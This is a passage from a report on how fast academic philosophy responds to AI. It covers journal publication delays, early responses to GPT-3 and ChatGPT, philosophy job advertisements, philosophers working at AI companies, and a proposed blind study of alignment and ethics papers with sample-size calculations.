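| External review at another | 3 months | End of November 2023 | PJIP's average |
| Revision | 2 months | End of January 2024 | Assumed |
| Further review | 2 months | End of March 2024 | Assumed |
| Acceptance to online release | 3 months | End of June 2024 | PJIP's average |

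The paper takes 19 months, eight with its author and 11 with journals. Each further rejection adds about three months, because philosophy journals generally don't let authors submit a paper to several journals at once.

Rejections are also common. The average acceptance rate across 50 journals in PJIP's data was 21%, but *Ethics* accepted only 1.5% of submissions and the *Philosophical Review* 2.2%. If every submission had an independent 21% chance, a paper would need 4.7 attempts on average, and the 3.7 rejections would take about a year. This is only a rough guide, because papers differ in quality and authors give up on some of them, but it suggests that repeated rejection can delay a paper more than any single journal's review.

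Finding reviewers also takes time. At the 13 journals with data, only 38% of invitations led to a completed review, so an editor has to invite about five people to get two reviews. A generalist journal may struggle to find five who understand both language models and the philosophical question, though no one seems to have measured review times by topic. AI may also be making the shortage worse. *Time for slow philosophy* argues that AI-generated manuscripts use up reviewers' attention even when journals reject them all. The essay argues that philosophers should publish more slowly, and it revives a 2015 proposal by the philosopher Jennifer Whiting to change how universities judge research for tenure and promotion.

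### Conferences, law and economics

Machine learning conferences can take as long as philosophy journals to reach a first decision. NeurIPS usually closes submissions in May, announces decisions in September and meets in December, and it accepts about a quarter of papers. Authors therefore wait about four months, no less than the average wait for a first decision in philosophy, but the NeurIPS decision is final and comes on a fixed date. If the philosopher in the example had met the May 2023 deadline and been accepted, she would have presented her paper that December, half a year before her journal article appeared. Computer scientists also post preprints, so people can read their work before it has been reviewed.

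Students edit most American law reviews, usually without peer review, and authors can submit to many at once, so an offer may arrive within weeks. Leading economics journals often take more than a year to accept a paper, but economists circulate working papers in the meantime. These practices make it doubtful that philosophy's journals are unusually slow. But they are general habits, not measurements like PJIP's, so they can't establish how the disciplines rank.

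### Responses to GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. On 30 July, Daily Nous posted *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a symposium by nine philosophers, introduced by its guest editor, Zimmermann. Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy* followed in August and connected the model to established debates in epistemology, aesthetics and the philosophy of mind.

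Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti published an early journal article on GPT-3 in *Minds and Machines* on 1 November 2020. They gave the model mathematical, semantic and ethical tests. *Imitating Imitation*, a reply posted online, objects that the tests were badly designed for what the two were trying to prove. Publishing quickly may have weakened the tests, though it is just as possible that another year of work would have left the same flaws.

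A neighbouring field in the humanities responded somewhat faster. *Can GPT-3 Pass a Writer's Turing Test?* (Elkins and Chun, 2020) appeared in the *Journal of Cultural Analytics* on 14 September, seven weeks before Floridi and Chiriatti's article. Rees (2022) published an essay in the interdisciplinary journal *Daedalus* much later, about two years after GPT-3's release. He argued that GPT-3 and similar models give rise to a new concept of language, a larger claim than a test of the model's abilities could support.

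Philosophers' early journal responses to ChatGPT appeared about seven months after its release. In June 2023, *Educational Philosophy and Theory* published *AI and the future of humanity* (Peters, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), which collected the reactions of 16 scholars. The same month, *AI & Society* published a paper by four philosophers arguing that language models cannot replace human research participants. That paper appears on a list of work from a fellowship for philosophers at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Dan Hendrycks's non-profit. The list also includes a call for papers for a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which Hendrycks edited with the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini.

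The table includes two later publications. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D’Alessandro, 2024) examines whether building duty-based moral rules into AI systems would make them safe. *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of “Philosophy of AI”* (Löhr, 2025) introduces the journal that Löhr and Vincent Müller founded in December 2023.

| Development | Response | Date | Time since release |
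|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Daily Nous symposium | 30 July 2020 | 2 months |
| GPT-3 | Elkins and Chun in a cultural analytics journal | 14 September 2020 | 3.5 months |
| GPT-3 | Floridi and Chiriatti in a specialist journal | 1 November 2020 | 5 months |
| GPT-3 | Rees in an interdisciplinary journal | Spring 2022 | About 2 years |
| ChatGPT | Call for papers on AI safety from a generalist journal | 20 June 2023 | 6.5 months |
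| ChatGPT | Peters and colleagues in a philosophy of education journal | June 2023 | 7 months |
| ChatGPT | Four philosophers in *AI & Society* | 30 June 2023 | 7 months |
| ChatGPT | D’Alessandro in a generalist journal | 13 June 2024 | 18 months |
| ChatGPT | First articles in *Philosophy of AI* | June 2025 | 2.5 years |

Some of these early responses may not be the first of their kind, and no one seems to have established which article on either model appeared first in a generalist journal. The table suggests that specialist journals respond within months and generalist journals more slowly, but it includes too few articles to show how large the difference usually is.

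Publication delays can also obscure what a paper is responding to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel posted their preprint on aligning language models with human values in September 2022, and *Philosophy & Technology* published it in April 2023. A reader who saw only the journal's date could mistake the paper for a quick reaction to ChatGPT, which came out after the preprint.

Some philosophers respond to AI in other disciplines' publications. Daily Nous cites Thomas Icard, a Stanford philosopher who worked with about 50 researchers on a project that tested 30 language models in 2022. Icard mainly helped to evaluate the models' reasoning. A search of philosophy journals would miss this work, although he was doing it before ChatGPT made language models famous.

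### One article's dates and two errors

D’Alessandro's article carries an acceptance date of 25 May 2024 and an online date of 13 June 2024, so *Philosophical Studies* needed only 19 days to release it. The article does not print the date on which the journal received it, which makes the length of the review impossible to calculate exactly. The call for papers allows an estimate. If D’Alessandro wrote for the special issue, as the subject and dates suggest, and submitted on the last possible day, the time since ChatGPT's release divides as follows:

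- from ChatGPT's release to the call for papers: 202 days
- from the call to the submission deadline: 134 days
- from the deadline to acceptance: 206 days
- from acceptance to online release: 19 days.

The total is 561 days, or about 18 months. The journal had the paper for 225 of those days, or 40%. More than half of the time passed before the submission deadline, so faster reviewing could have removed only part of the lag. The article is about the moral rules an AI system should follow, not ChatGPT specifically, so one could also choose a different starting date.

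The article is in the journal's 2025 volume, so measuring to the issue date gives a lag of at least 25 months, even though the paper was free to read online after 18 months. Using issue dates therefore makes philosophy seem slower to respond than it is.

Counting only papers already in print makes the average lag look shorter than it is. Suppose ten philosophers respond to the same model, and their papers come out 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 18, 22, 26, 30 and 36 months after its release. The average lag is 18.2 months. A researcher who collects the papers at 18 months would get an average of 11.3 months, because the four slowest papers would not be out yet.

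This error also distorts comparisons between models. By October 2026, philosophers had had more than six years to respond to GPT-3 but less than four to respond to ChatGPT. Papers that take a long time to publish are more likely to be missing for ChatGPT, so philosophers could seem to have sped up even if their habits had not changed. A fair comparison would cover the same number of months after each model's release. The two errors work in opposite directions but may not cancel out, since one depends on when the researcher looks and the other on how long articles wait for an issue.

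### AI in philosophy journals since 1940

The longest count of philosophers' interest in AI is in Schwitzgebel's *Discussion Arcs for Topics and Philosophers* (2026), which covers 1940 to 2025 in five-year periods. He searched the *Philosopher's Index*, a database of philosophical publications, for articles with a given term in the title, abstract or keywords. To allow for the growth of philosophy itself, he divided the number of matches by the number of articles with common words such as "ethics", "mind" or "logic" in their titles or abstracts. The number of articles with these common words rose from 457 in the early 1940s to 33,552 in 2016–2020, so without this correction almost any topic would appear to be growing rapidly.

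Use of the term "artificial intelligence" in philosophy journals has risen sharply in recent years, after a smaller peak in the late 1980s. The earlier peak roughly coincided with a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Philosophers' interest may therefore have followed the technology fairly closely. But a five-year period can hide a lag of two or three years, and a search for "artificial intelligence" misses any article that mentions only "language models".

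Philosophy journals have been slow to respond to other ideas too. In 1975 Hilary Putnam published his "Twin Earth" thought experiment, about a planet where the liquid people call "water" has a different chemical make-up. It became one of the best-known arguments in the philosophy of language, yet Schwitzgebel finds that discussion of it peaked only in the 1990s. Weatherson, in *A History of Philosophy Journals Using Topic Modeling*, grouped articles by the words they tend to share and found similar delays. The journals he studied did not take up logical positivism in earnest until its supporters were already trying to defend its central principle against objections. They barely mentioned Gottlob Frege, now a central figure in logic, until late in the twentieth century.

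Cognitive science, which overlaps with AI, peaked at 2.2% of articles in twelve leading journals in 2008, according to *Cognitive Science*, a chapter from the same project. That was almost three decades after researchers founded the Cognitive Science Society. Coverage also varied between journals, averaging 2.0% of articles in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* over the whole period but only 0.2% in *Ethics*. The 2008 peak is weak evidence of how quickly the earliest philosophers reacted, but it suggests that a topic can take decades to spread through the discipline.

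No one seems to have published yearly counts of AI articles that separate generalist from specialist philosophy journals. Specialist journals have multiplied, so an overall rise could come entirely from them while generalist journals hardly changed. *AI & Society* dates from 1987, *Minds and Machines* from 1991, *Ethics and Information Technology* from 1999 and *AI and Ethics* from the early 2020s. But generalist journals also published on AI before ChatGPT. A commenter on Daily Nous pointed to a 2022 article in *Synthese* by John Symons and Ramón Alvarado on how data science can treat people unjustly as sources of knowledge.

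Löhr says that no existing journal was devoted solely to the philosophy of AI. His own journal published its first articles 18 months after it was founded. Over 20% of philosophy job advertisements now mention AI, according to Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge* (2026), so more papers are likely.

### Work that came before the systems

A measure of lag can only count papers that follow a development, so it leaves out work by philosophers who described a problem before engineers built anything that had it. Some of the main ideas in alignment began this way.

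In 1960 Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* about machines that act too fast for people to intervene. He argued that if we cannot stop such a machine, we had better be sure that the purpose we give it is the one we really want. This concern is close to the modern alignment problem. Because Wiener was a mathematician, his article is better evidence that philosophical questions about AI arose early than that professional philosophers raised them quickly.

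Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay on the frame problem is clearly philosophy. The problem is how a system can work out which consequences of an action matter without checking them all. Dennett imagined a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers then build a robot that considers the side effects of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still working through irrelevant ones. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* included negative side effects among its five problems. Dennett wrote decades before today's systems, but 15 years after the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969.

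Nick Bostrom's work is the strongest case of a philosopher anticipating developments in AI. In a 2003 essay he described a superintelligent machine that pursues its goal of making paperclips until it has turned the whole Earth into paperclip factories. In 2012 *Minds and Machines* published his argument for instrumental convergence. He developed both ideas in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, six years before GPT-3. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) still cites the book as an example of theoretical work on alignment.

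These works weaken the charge that philosophers only react to AI after the fact. The profession as a whole may still be slow, because a few people can be decades ahead while most of their colleagues take no notice. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow posted a draft called *Instrumental Convergence?* in June 2023, 11 years after Bostrom's article. Philosophers had discussed the idea in between, but it was not yet a standard topic in generalist journals.

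Counts of philosophy journal articles would also miss most of this early work. Wiener wrote for a science journal, Dennett's essay and Bostrom's 2003 paper came out in edited volumes, and *Superintelligence* is a book. Only Bostrom's 2012 article would appear in the counts.

### Alignment and ethics in recent collections

Special issues and new journals roughly show how far philosophers have taken up each subject. "Large Language Models: A Philosophical Reckoning", a collection in *Ethics and Information Technology*, leans strongly towards ethics and the theory of knowledge. *LLMs and their bullshit potential* (McCarty 2025) lists ten of its papers, on subjects including propaganda, chatbots that imitate the dead, trust, and the injustice that biased language technology can cause. Two discuss whether chatbots produce "bullshit", in the philosophical sense of speech indifferent to the truth.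 Judging by the titles, only one, on the limits of fine-tuning, is close to alignment.

By contrast, seven of the 11 articles that Löhr describes in the first volume of *Philosophy of AI* are about existential risk. Three are about whether language models use words meaningfully, and one is about responsible decisions. But six of the seven are from a single exchange: one article, four commentaries and a reply. Without all the commentaries and replies, there would be two articles on existential risk, two on language and one on responsibility.

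Editors choose the theme of a special issue, which largely determines its contents, so neither collection shows what philosophers in general prefer. The special issue of *Philosophical Studies* is more significant because it brought AI safety into a well-known generalist journal. PhilArchive also lists Christian Tarsney's paper on deception and manipulation by generative AI as forthcoming in that journal. The paper covers both political misinformation and future systems that might deceive people for their own purposes, so it could count as ethics or as safety.

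Philosophers have also begun to survey alignment research for one another. D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the areas of AI safety where philosophers have contributed most or could do so. These include scalable oversight, interpretability and corrigibility (designing systems that people can correct or switch off). The review is evidence that alignment now has a place in academic philosophy, but its wording does not make clear how much of the philosophical work already exists.

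The same few people recur in this literature. Kirk-Giannini edited the special issue, co-wrote the review and published a short article, *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, in *Philosophy and Technology*. He also wrote a Daily Nous post on AI wellbeing with Simon Goldstein, which is listed among the work from the CAIS fellowship. Goldstein later co-wrote the main article on existential risk in *Philosophy of AI*. A non-profit's fellowship helped to bring alignment into philosophy journals, and the discipline's response to ChatGPT may seem fast partly because a small group of philosophers had outside support.

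## Philosophers' posts, company jobs and informal writing on AI

Philosophy departments now often ask for AI expertise when hiring. About one in six of their job advertisements in 2025 mentioned AI, up from about one in a hundred in 2013. AI companies employ far fewer philosophers than philosophy departments do, mainly to work on how a model should behave and whether it could deserve moral concern. Much of what philosophers write about AI appears in company documents, preprints and blogs, so counts of journal articles don't include it.

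### Advertised university posts

Lassiter, a philosopher at Gonzaga University, used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to search PhilJobs, the main job board for philosophy in the English-speaking world. He looked for ads from 2013 to 2026 that mentioned AI or a related term, such as "machine learning" or "robotics". Their share of all ads rose from roughly 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. Leiter Reports took a figure of over 20% from the same analysis, probably for the first months of 2026. Those months are hard to compare with a full year because American universities advertise many of their permanent posts in the autumn.

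The share had an earlier peak in 2020, then fell and did not recover until 2023. Lassiter attributes the peak to GPT-3 and the pandemic. The pandemic seems the better explanation, because he found that the number of AI posts held steady while the total rose in 2021 and 2022. For example, if 30 out of 400 ads mention AI, the share is 7.5%. If the total then recovers to 600 and 30 still mention AI, the share drops to 5%, although no department has lost interest. GPT-3 may also have come too late to affect many of the 2020 ads, because OpenAI released it in late May and departments usually need months to get a post approved.

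Lassiter estimates that about 11% of the ads he counted have little to do with AI, mostly those from before 2019. He also thinks he missed between 100 and 280 genuine AI ads, mainly because his first list of terms lacked "algorithmic fairness", "explainability" and "trustworthy AI". The missed ads may outnumber the irrelevant ones, although he treats them as the smaller problem. Even if he missed only 100, he would need to have counted more than about 900 ads for the irrelevant ones to outnumber them. His error rates imply that the site carried very roughly 7,000 to 10,000 ads in total, so AI ads would have had to average around a tenth of the total, when their share started at 1%. The true numbers may therefore be somewhat higher than he reports, and ethics posts are the most likely to be missing. He puts the uncertainty in any one year at 10 to 15%, which is far too little to explain a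 sixteenfold rise.

A department that mentions AI in a job ad does not always hire a philosopher of AI. Philosophy ads name an "area of specialisation", the subject the new hire will research, and often list several. In an earlier analysis, *aos for 2022 2023*, Lassiter counted such an ad once under each area. A search for AI terms will find an ad for someone in bioethics, environmental ethics or AI ethics, even if the department hires a bioethicist. The areas also don't separate alignment from ethics. A post in "ethics of AI" could go to someone who studies biased lending or to someone who studies which values a chatbot should have.

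Posts in the philosophy of technology are even harder to count, because PhilJobs has no category for them. Lassiter checked 50 other ads from each year to see how many technology posts his keywords had missed. He found none for 2013 and 2014, but with samples that small, up to about 7% of the other ads in those years could still have been technology posts. He is more confident that ads seldom combine AI with the philosophy of technology, since only about 14% of AI ads mention both. He takes this as a sign that departments are neglecting older traditions of thinking about machines.

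Many of the AI posts are long-term commitments. Junior positions have made up more than half of them since 2015, and 2016 was the last full year in which fixed-term posts outnumbered tenure-track ones. A department may keep a tenure-track hire for decades, so these ads are stronger evidence of attention than a conference or a special issue, though weaker evidence of philosophers' own interests. Commenters on Lassiter's Daily Nous post suggested that outside funding and student demand explained much of the rise, though one objected that a popular course doesn't require a specialist researcher. Another advised job-seekers to "throw a bone" to AI in some of their publications and return to their own subjects once hired. If many people follow that advice, the job market will cause some of the future growth in journal articles on AI.

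### What company philosophers work on

Google DeepMind and Anthropic each employ at least six philosophers, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Rzeczpospolita's *Czy AI może mieć moralność*. In March, Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) named four at Anthropic and five at DeepMind, and it added a fifth at Anthropic in July. At the end of June, University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them".

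The table lists the people whose work is described in some detail, and uses the definitions of alignment and ethics from the start of this report. The descriptions come from Daily Nous and its readers, *Rzeczpospolita*, and Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today’s Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026).

| Philosopher | Company | Work | Closest field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amanda Askell | Anthropic, since 2021 | The behaviour of the chatbot Claude | Both |
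| Joe Carlsmith | Anthropic, since 2025 | Claude's character | Both |
| Harvey Lederman | Anthropic, announced July 2026 | "Alignment and character" | Both, leaning to alignment |
| Iason Gabriel | Google DeepMind | AI and morality, including alignment with human values | Both |
| Henry Shevlin | Google DeepMind, recent hire | Machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, readiness for human-level AI | Mostly ethics |
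| Geoff Keeling | Google DeepMind | AI welfare; workshops on the moral effects of products | Ethics |
| Ken Archer | Microsoft | Responsible AI | Mostly ethics |

Askell's work shows why "alignment" or "ethics" alone is often too narrow a label, since her job covers both choosing a model's values and getting the model to follow them. She led work on the latest version of Claude's constitution, a 78-page statement of principles that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to shape the model. *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, an *Economist* article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that Claude's constitutions have drawn on Immanuel Kant, Apple's terms of service and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

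The table is some evidence against the saying that companies do alignment and universities do ethics, but most of the ethics in it concerns the values a model should have, or what people might owe to a model that could suffer. A study of whether a lender's model gives women lower credit limits would fit best in Archer's job at Microsoft, and perhaps in Keeling's workshops. Companies could therefore employ more moral philosophers without giving fairness more attention.

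The number of philosophers involved is easy to exaggerate. Luciano Floridi, now at Yale, told *The Economist* that departures from philosophy departments amounted to a "haemorrhaging". Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) called this "obviously nonsense", because there are still far more people with philosophy doctorates than jobs for them, and asked for figures. The available figures support that reply. If 2025 was an average year for PhilJobs, 16% of its ads would be around 100 posts, several times the number of philosophers known to work at Anthropic and DeepMind. Some of those philosophers have also kept a university role, including Lederman, who says he will continue to teach at New York University.

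Floridi's complaint is more plausible for the small group of philosophers who already know AI well. David Chalmers, who works on consciousness at New York University, thinks demand for philosophers trained in AI now exceeds supply. Losing a dozen of these philosophers would hardly affect philosophy as a whole but could badly weaken the few departments where they taught.

OpenAI's contribution is the least clear. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed rules for ChatGPT. Daily Nous listed no philosophers at OpenAI, so he probably meant people the company had consulted.

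Philosophers also do less visible work for AI companies. Samuel Elgin described his consulting in a comment on the Daily Nous list. He gives a model a moral dilemma, questions it about the weak points in its answer, and writes a report for the company on the quality of its reasoning. Philosophers held such jobs before chatbots existed. Cycorp, which spent decades trying to write human common sense down in formal logic, hired them as "ontological engineers". One of them, Tim O'Keefe, specialized in ancient philosophy and got the job because he could teach logic.

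Some critics suspect "ethics-washing", in which a company hires a philosopher mainly to look responsible. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, told Observer that the companies were hiring people who "probe the issues", not publicists. But he once taught Shevlin, so he is not a neutral judge, and a company can ignore even a good philosopher. A better test is whether the work changes a product. The constitution passes this test because Anthropic uses it to shape Claude. The effects of research on machine consciousness are harder to judge from outside. Gabriel attributes an industry-wide fall in invented facts to attempts to teach models humility, but many other changes in training could have caused it.

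### Fellowships and centres

The Center for AI Safety, whose fellowship helped bring alignment into philosophy journals, also helped support a philosopher whose best-known later work is in ethics. Robert Long worked at the centre and went on to run Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. He co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* with Jeff Sebo. The paper argues that people should avoid both harming AI systems that matter morally and giving moral weight to systems that don't. In March 2026, Daily Nous was unsure whether the centre still employed any philosophers.

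University programmes lean more clearly towards ethics. Northeastern University, which published *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* in response to the *Economist* article, runs a nine-week summer programme that trains philosophy graduate students in AI and data ethics. Some centres were active before ChatGPT. Commenters on the 2022 Daily Nous post about philosophers' lack of attention to language models pointed to Shannon Vallor's group at Edinburgh and the Oxford Internet Institute's many papers on AI ethics.

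The University of Illinois shows how a single department can build up the subject. Turner (2025), in *Deep thinking in an age of artificial thought*, describes three steps it took in two years:

- In 2023 it hired Alison Duncan Kerr, who studies people's emotions towards AI.
- In autumn 2024 it started a three-course certificate in the ethics of AI, open to students of any subject.
- In February 2025 it launched a forum on human flourishing in a digital age, led by John Schwenkler, with seminars and outreach to schools.

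Another member of the department, Benjamin Levinstein, won a large grant from the Mellon Foundation to study how AI systems make decisions and whether they have beliefs. By March 2026, Daily Nous listed him at Anthropic. His case suggests that one researcher can have public, philanthropic and company support in turn, which makes it hard to credit his research to one sector.

### Work outside the journals

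Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's preprint and the Daily Nous symposium on GPT-3 both reached readers months ahead of the journals, but nobody seems to have measured how long philosophers' work usually takes to go from first public draft to published article. One commenter on the 2022 Daily Nous post linked to a preprint of his paper on injustice in AI datasets, which was under review. He was also writing about AI on a group blog, so readers could follow his ideas well before any journal accepted them.

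The Prindle Post (2026) estimates that journals carry "much (but not all)" of philosophy's newest work. Claude's constitution may well affect more people than any journal article on machine ethics, yet neither a search of philosophy journals nor a count of conference papers would find it. Both would also miss *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Keeling's workshops and Elgin's reports, which only his clients read. A journal count is therefore most likely to miss philosophers who work for companies and non-profits, so it understates how much philosophers contribute to alignment.

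Citation counts can also miss informal readers. PhilArchive recorded 770 downloads of *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* (2023) but listed only one work citing it. Some people download a paper without reading it, and the archive misses some citations, but the difference is large.

Blog posts can appear without anyone checking them, and a lively thread can give a false impression of how many philosophers are working on a subject. Fifty comments, for example, may come from twenty people who have no plans to write anything longer.

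### Studying AI and using it

Discussions of how philosophers should respond to AI often don't distinguish between studying AI, such as asking whether a chatbot can have beliefs, and using it, such as asking a chatbot to find articles on Aristotle. A philosopher can do either without the other.

Levinstein did both at Illinois. His Mellon project was about AI, and he and his colleague Kevin Scharp were also trying to build a system that would choose a topic, research it and write a publishable philosophy paper by itself. The system made more than 50 calls to AI models, and Scharp admitted that it did not yet work.

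The distinction matters for measurement because a search for "artificial intelligence" also finds articles on whether journals should accept papers written by chatbots. Those articles are about how philosophers work and are weak evidence of attention to alignment or ethics. Lassiter notes that his data cover only philosophers who investigate AI and that little information exists on how many use it.

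Using AI seems to arouse stronger feelings than studying it. In February 2026 Daily Nous posted about PhilLit, a tool that finds and summarises philosophical writing. Daily Nous' follow-up, *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI*, recounts how a reader had ChatGPT predict the comments and then compare its prediction with the real ones. ChatGPT predicted a practical debate about accuracy and bias, but many commenters treated the tool as a threat to reading, writing and intellectual community. The follow-up post drew similar anger, partly at the idea of letting a chatbot summarise colleagues' comments.

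### Whether slowness is a fault

The case for speed is that some answers are useful only for a limited time. Semafor's *AI revolution boosts work for philosophers* cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 phrase for this, "philosophy with a deadline". Bostrom was thinking of superintelligence, but the point also applies to smaller decisions. If a company releases a chatbot next month, it has to decide now what the chatbot should do when a user asks for help with a lie. A better answer published in a journal three years later cannot affect that decision, though it may improve the next one.

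*Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* argues that philosophers have a prima facie obligation, meaning one that can be outweighed, to put significant effort into all three activities in its title. The argument relies on a prediction that AI tools could change philosophy as much as writing did. Someone who expects a smaller effect could agree that some philosophers should study AI but deny that the profession has a general duty to build or use it.

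The best-known recent attack on such enthusiasm is Kaufman's *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, posted on Leiter Reports in August 2026. He mainly criticizes colleagues who use AI for their research and defend it as a faster way to accumulate truths. He argues that philosophy will never accumulate truths, because philosophers have disagreed about free will, morality and knowledge for millennia. He thinks philosophy is closer to literature, and that it matters whose voice a work expresses and which conversations produced it.

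Part of Kaufman's attack concerns the study of AI. He complained that the excitement had revived functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of, which would allow a machine to have a mind. He also mocked colleagues who worry about duties to AI while people go hungry. But he did not argue that philosophers should be slow to study AI, and he wrote the post from notes for two talks he was to give on its effects, one of them to a class on the philosophy of technology.

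In several replies, commenters disputed Kaufman's history, arguing that functionalism had never gone away and was the most popular view of the mind in a large survey of philosophers. Kaufman conceded that it was "perhaps, not a 'dead letter'", but maintained that it had been in decline. One commenter pointed out that philosophers once argued over whether matter consists of atoms, and that such questions stop looking philosophical once somebody answers them. The philosopher David Wallace added that Kaufman's case depended on controversial assumptions about minds and philosophy.

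A mathematician who works in AI argued in the same thread that philosophers may not be able to take their time, even if Kaufman is right that they will never agree. He wrote that it is already easy to train a system that insists it is conscious and demands equal rights, whether or not it has any experiences. Courts, companies and the public will have to respond to such a system before philosophers settle what consciousness is. Philosophers could still help by showing which arguments fail and what each possible response would commit people to.

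Moving quickly also has risks, which are clearest in hiring. Leiter Reports predicts "a lot of weak appointments", because few philosophers have real expertise in AI. A commenter on Lassiter's post worried that even if the interest in AI is a passing fashion, its effects will last, since the people hired now will publish on AI and train students to do the same. He thought AI jobs already outnumbered ten years' worth of jobs in aesthetics. But hardly anyone in any discipline has long experience with generative AI, and departments that wait for experts will have done little to train them. A department can reduce the risk by hiring someone with a strong record in an established area, such as the theory of knowledge, who has begun to apply it to AI.

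## Studies that would test the claims

The existing evidence can't show whether companies do little ethics work or just publish little of it, or whether philosophers respond to AI more slowly than lawyers and economists. Three studies could answer most of this: a comparison of papers in which the coders don't know where the authors work, a survey of working time, and a study that tracks how four disciplines respond to the same AI developments. A separate question is whether work on alignment takes anything away from work on ethics, or the reverse. The best experiments on this so far tested members of the public, so testing researchers and funders would take a different design.

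### A blind comparison of papers

The research team would publish its definitions before collecting papers. It would report every result under both narrow and broad definitions, because the choice between them could determine the answer.

| Subject | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Making systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, including training on human feedback, scalable oversight and tests for deception | All of AI safety, which adds robustness, interpretability, misuse and tests for dangerous capabilities |
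| Ethics | Fairness, accountability, transparency and moral questions about AI | Adds privacy, misinformation, copyright and effects on jobs |

The team would then draw a random sample of papers released between January 2024 and June 2026. The sample would need to include papers from company websites and law and philosophy journals as well as conference proceedings. The team should also report results for computer science separately, because universities have law and philosophy departments and companies mostly don't. That difference alone could make universities look more devoted to ethics.

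Two coders would read each paper's title, abstract and introduction without the authors' names, affiliations or acknowledgements. Model names would also need to be masked, since a paper on the internal workings of an unreleased Claude model almost certainly comes from Anthropic. Afterwards the coders would guess each paper's sector. If they guessed much better than chance, the blinding failed. The study should also shuffle the order of the papers, and the list of categories for each one, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did when they labelled risks.

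The coders would label each paper as alignment, ethics, both or neither. The earlier example of a reward model that penalises African American English would count as "both", because fixing it corrects a bias and improves how well the model captures people's preferences. The main analysis would leave such papers out, and a second would count each one as half an alignment paper and half an ethics paper. The team would need the "neither" papers to calculate each subject's share of everything a sector publishes. A third coder would settle disagreements, and the team would report how often the first two agreed before any discussion.

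The team would divide each paper's credit among its authors, as Strauss and colleagues did. Strauss and colleagues found little co-authorship between the companies and universities they studied, so this step may change the results less than expected.

### How many papers it would take

Suppose that alignment makes up 60% of companies' alignment and ethics papers and 50% of universities'. Relative specialisation would then be 1.5. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. With shares p₁ and p₂ and their average p, the number of papers needed from each sector is

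n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For proportions of 0.6 and 0.5, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires a sample of (1.379 + 0.588)² ÷ 0.01, or about 387, in each group. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the Cambridge research unit MRC CBU, gives 389. For a 90% chance, the unit's *Sample sizes required per group for 90 power with a two-tailed test* gives 521.

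The number changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Papers needed from each sector |
|---|---|
| Shares of 60% and 50%, 80% chance of detection | 389 |
| The same, 90% chance of detection | 521 |
| Shares of 30% and 20%, 80% chance of detection | 295 |
| Shares of 60% and 50%, but coders put 10% of each subject's papers under the other | About 610 |
| Shares of 60% and 50%, papers from 40 laboratories in each sector | About 720 |

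The third row is closer to the result we would expect under the narrow definition. Only about a quarter of the conference tracker's safety papers were on alignment in the strict sense. If the same share held for Roytburg and Miller's collection, alignment would make up about a fifth of the combined total.

Coding errors make the sectors look more alike, so the study needs more papers to detect a difference. At the error rate in the fourth row, a true gap of ten points shrinks to eight, and the study needs over 50% more papers.

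Papers from the same laboratory also tend to resemble each other, so ten of them carry less information than ten from different places. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of papers per laboratory and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between laboratories. With 18 papers from each laboratory and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.85, which raises 389 to about 720. Some laboratories would contribute many papers and others only one. *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials* describes how to adjust the multiplier when only part of a sample comes in clusters.

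Under this correction, if ρ is 0.05, a study would need at least 20 laboratories per sector to generalise about companies and universities at large, however many papers each laboratory contributed. A study of five companies can still describe those five, and the correction doesn't apply in that case.

There may not be enough company papers. Strauss and colleagues had 255 after dividing credit among authors, and many of those were on neither alignment nor ethics. A team that found 255 suitable company papers could make up for the shortage by using about 820 university papers, which would give the same precision as 389 from each. Covering a later period and more companies would also help.

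Finding the papers may be harder than coding them. About 6% of the papers at the conferences Roytburg and Miller studied were on safety or ethics, so the team would have to screen around 6,200 from each sector to find 389. A language model could do the first screening, with instructions to keep every doubtful case. If it missed ethics papers more often than alignment papers, but to the same degree in both sectors, relative specialisation would stay the same. But if company authors describe work on bias as product quality, the model could miss a larger share of their ethics papers and skew the result, so people should check a sample of the rejected papers from each sector.

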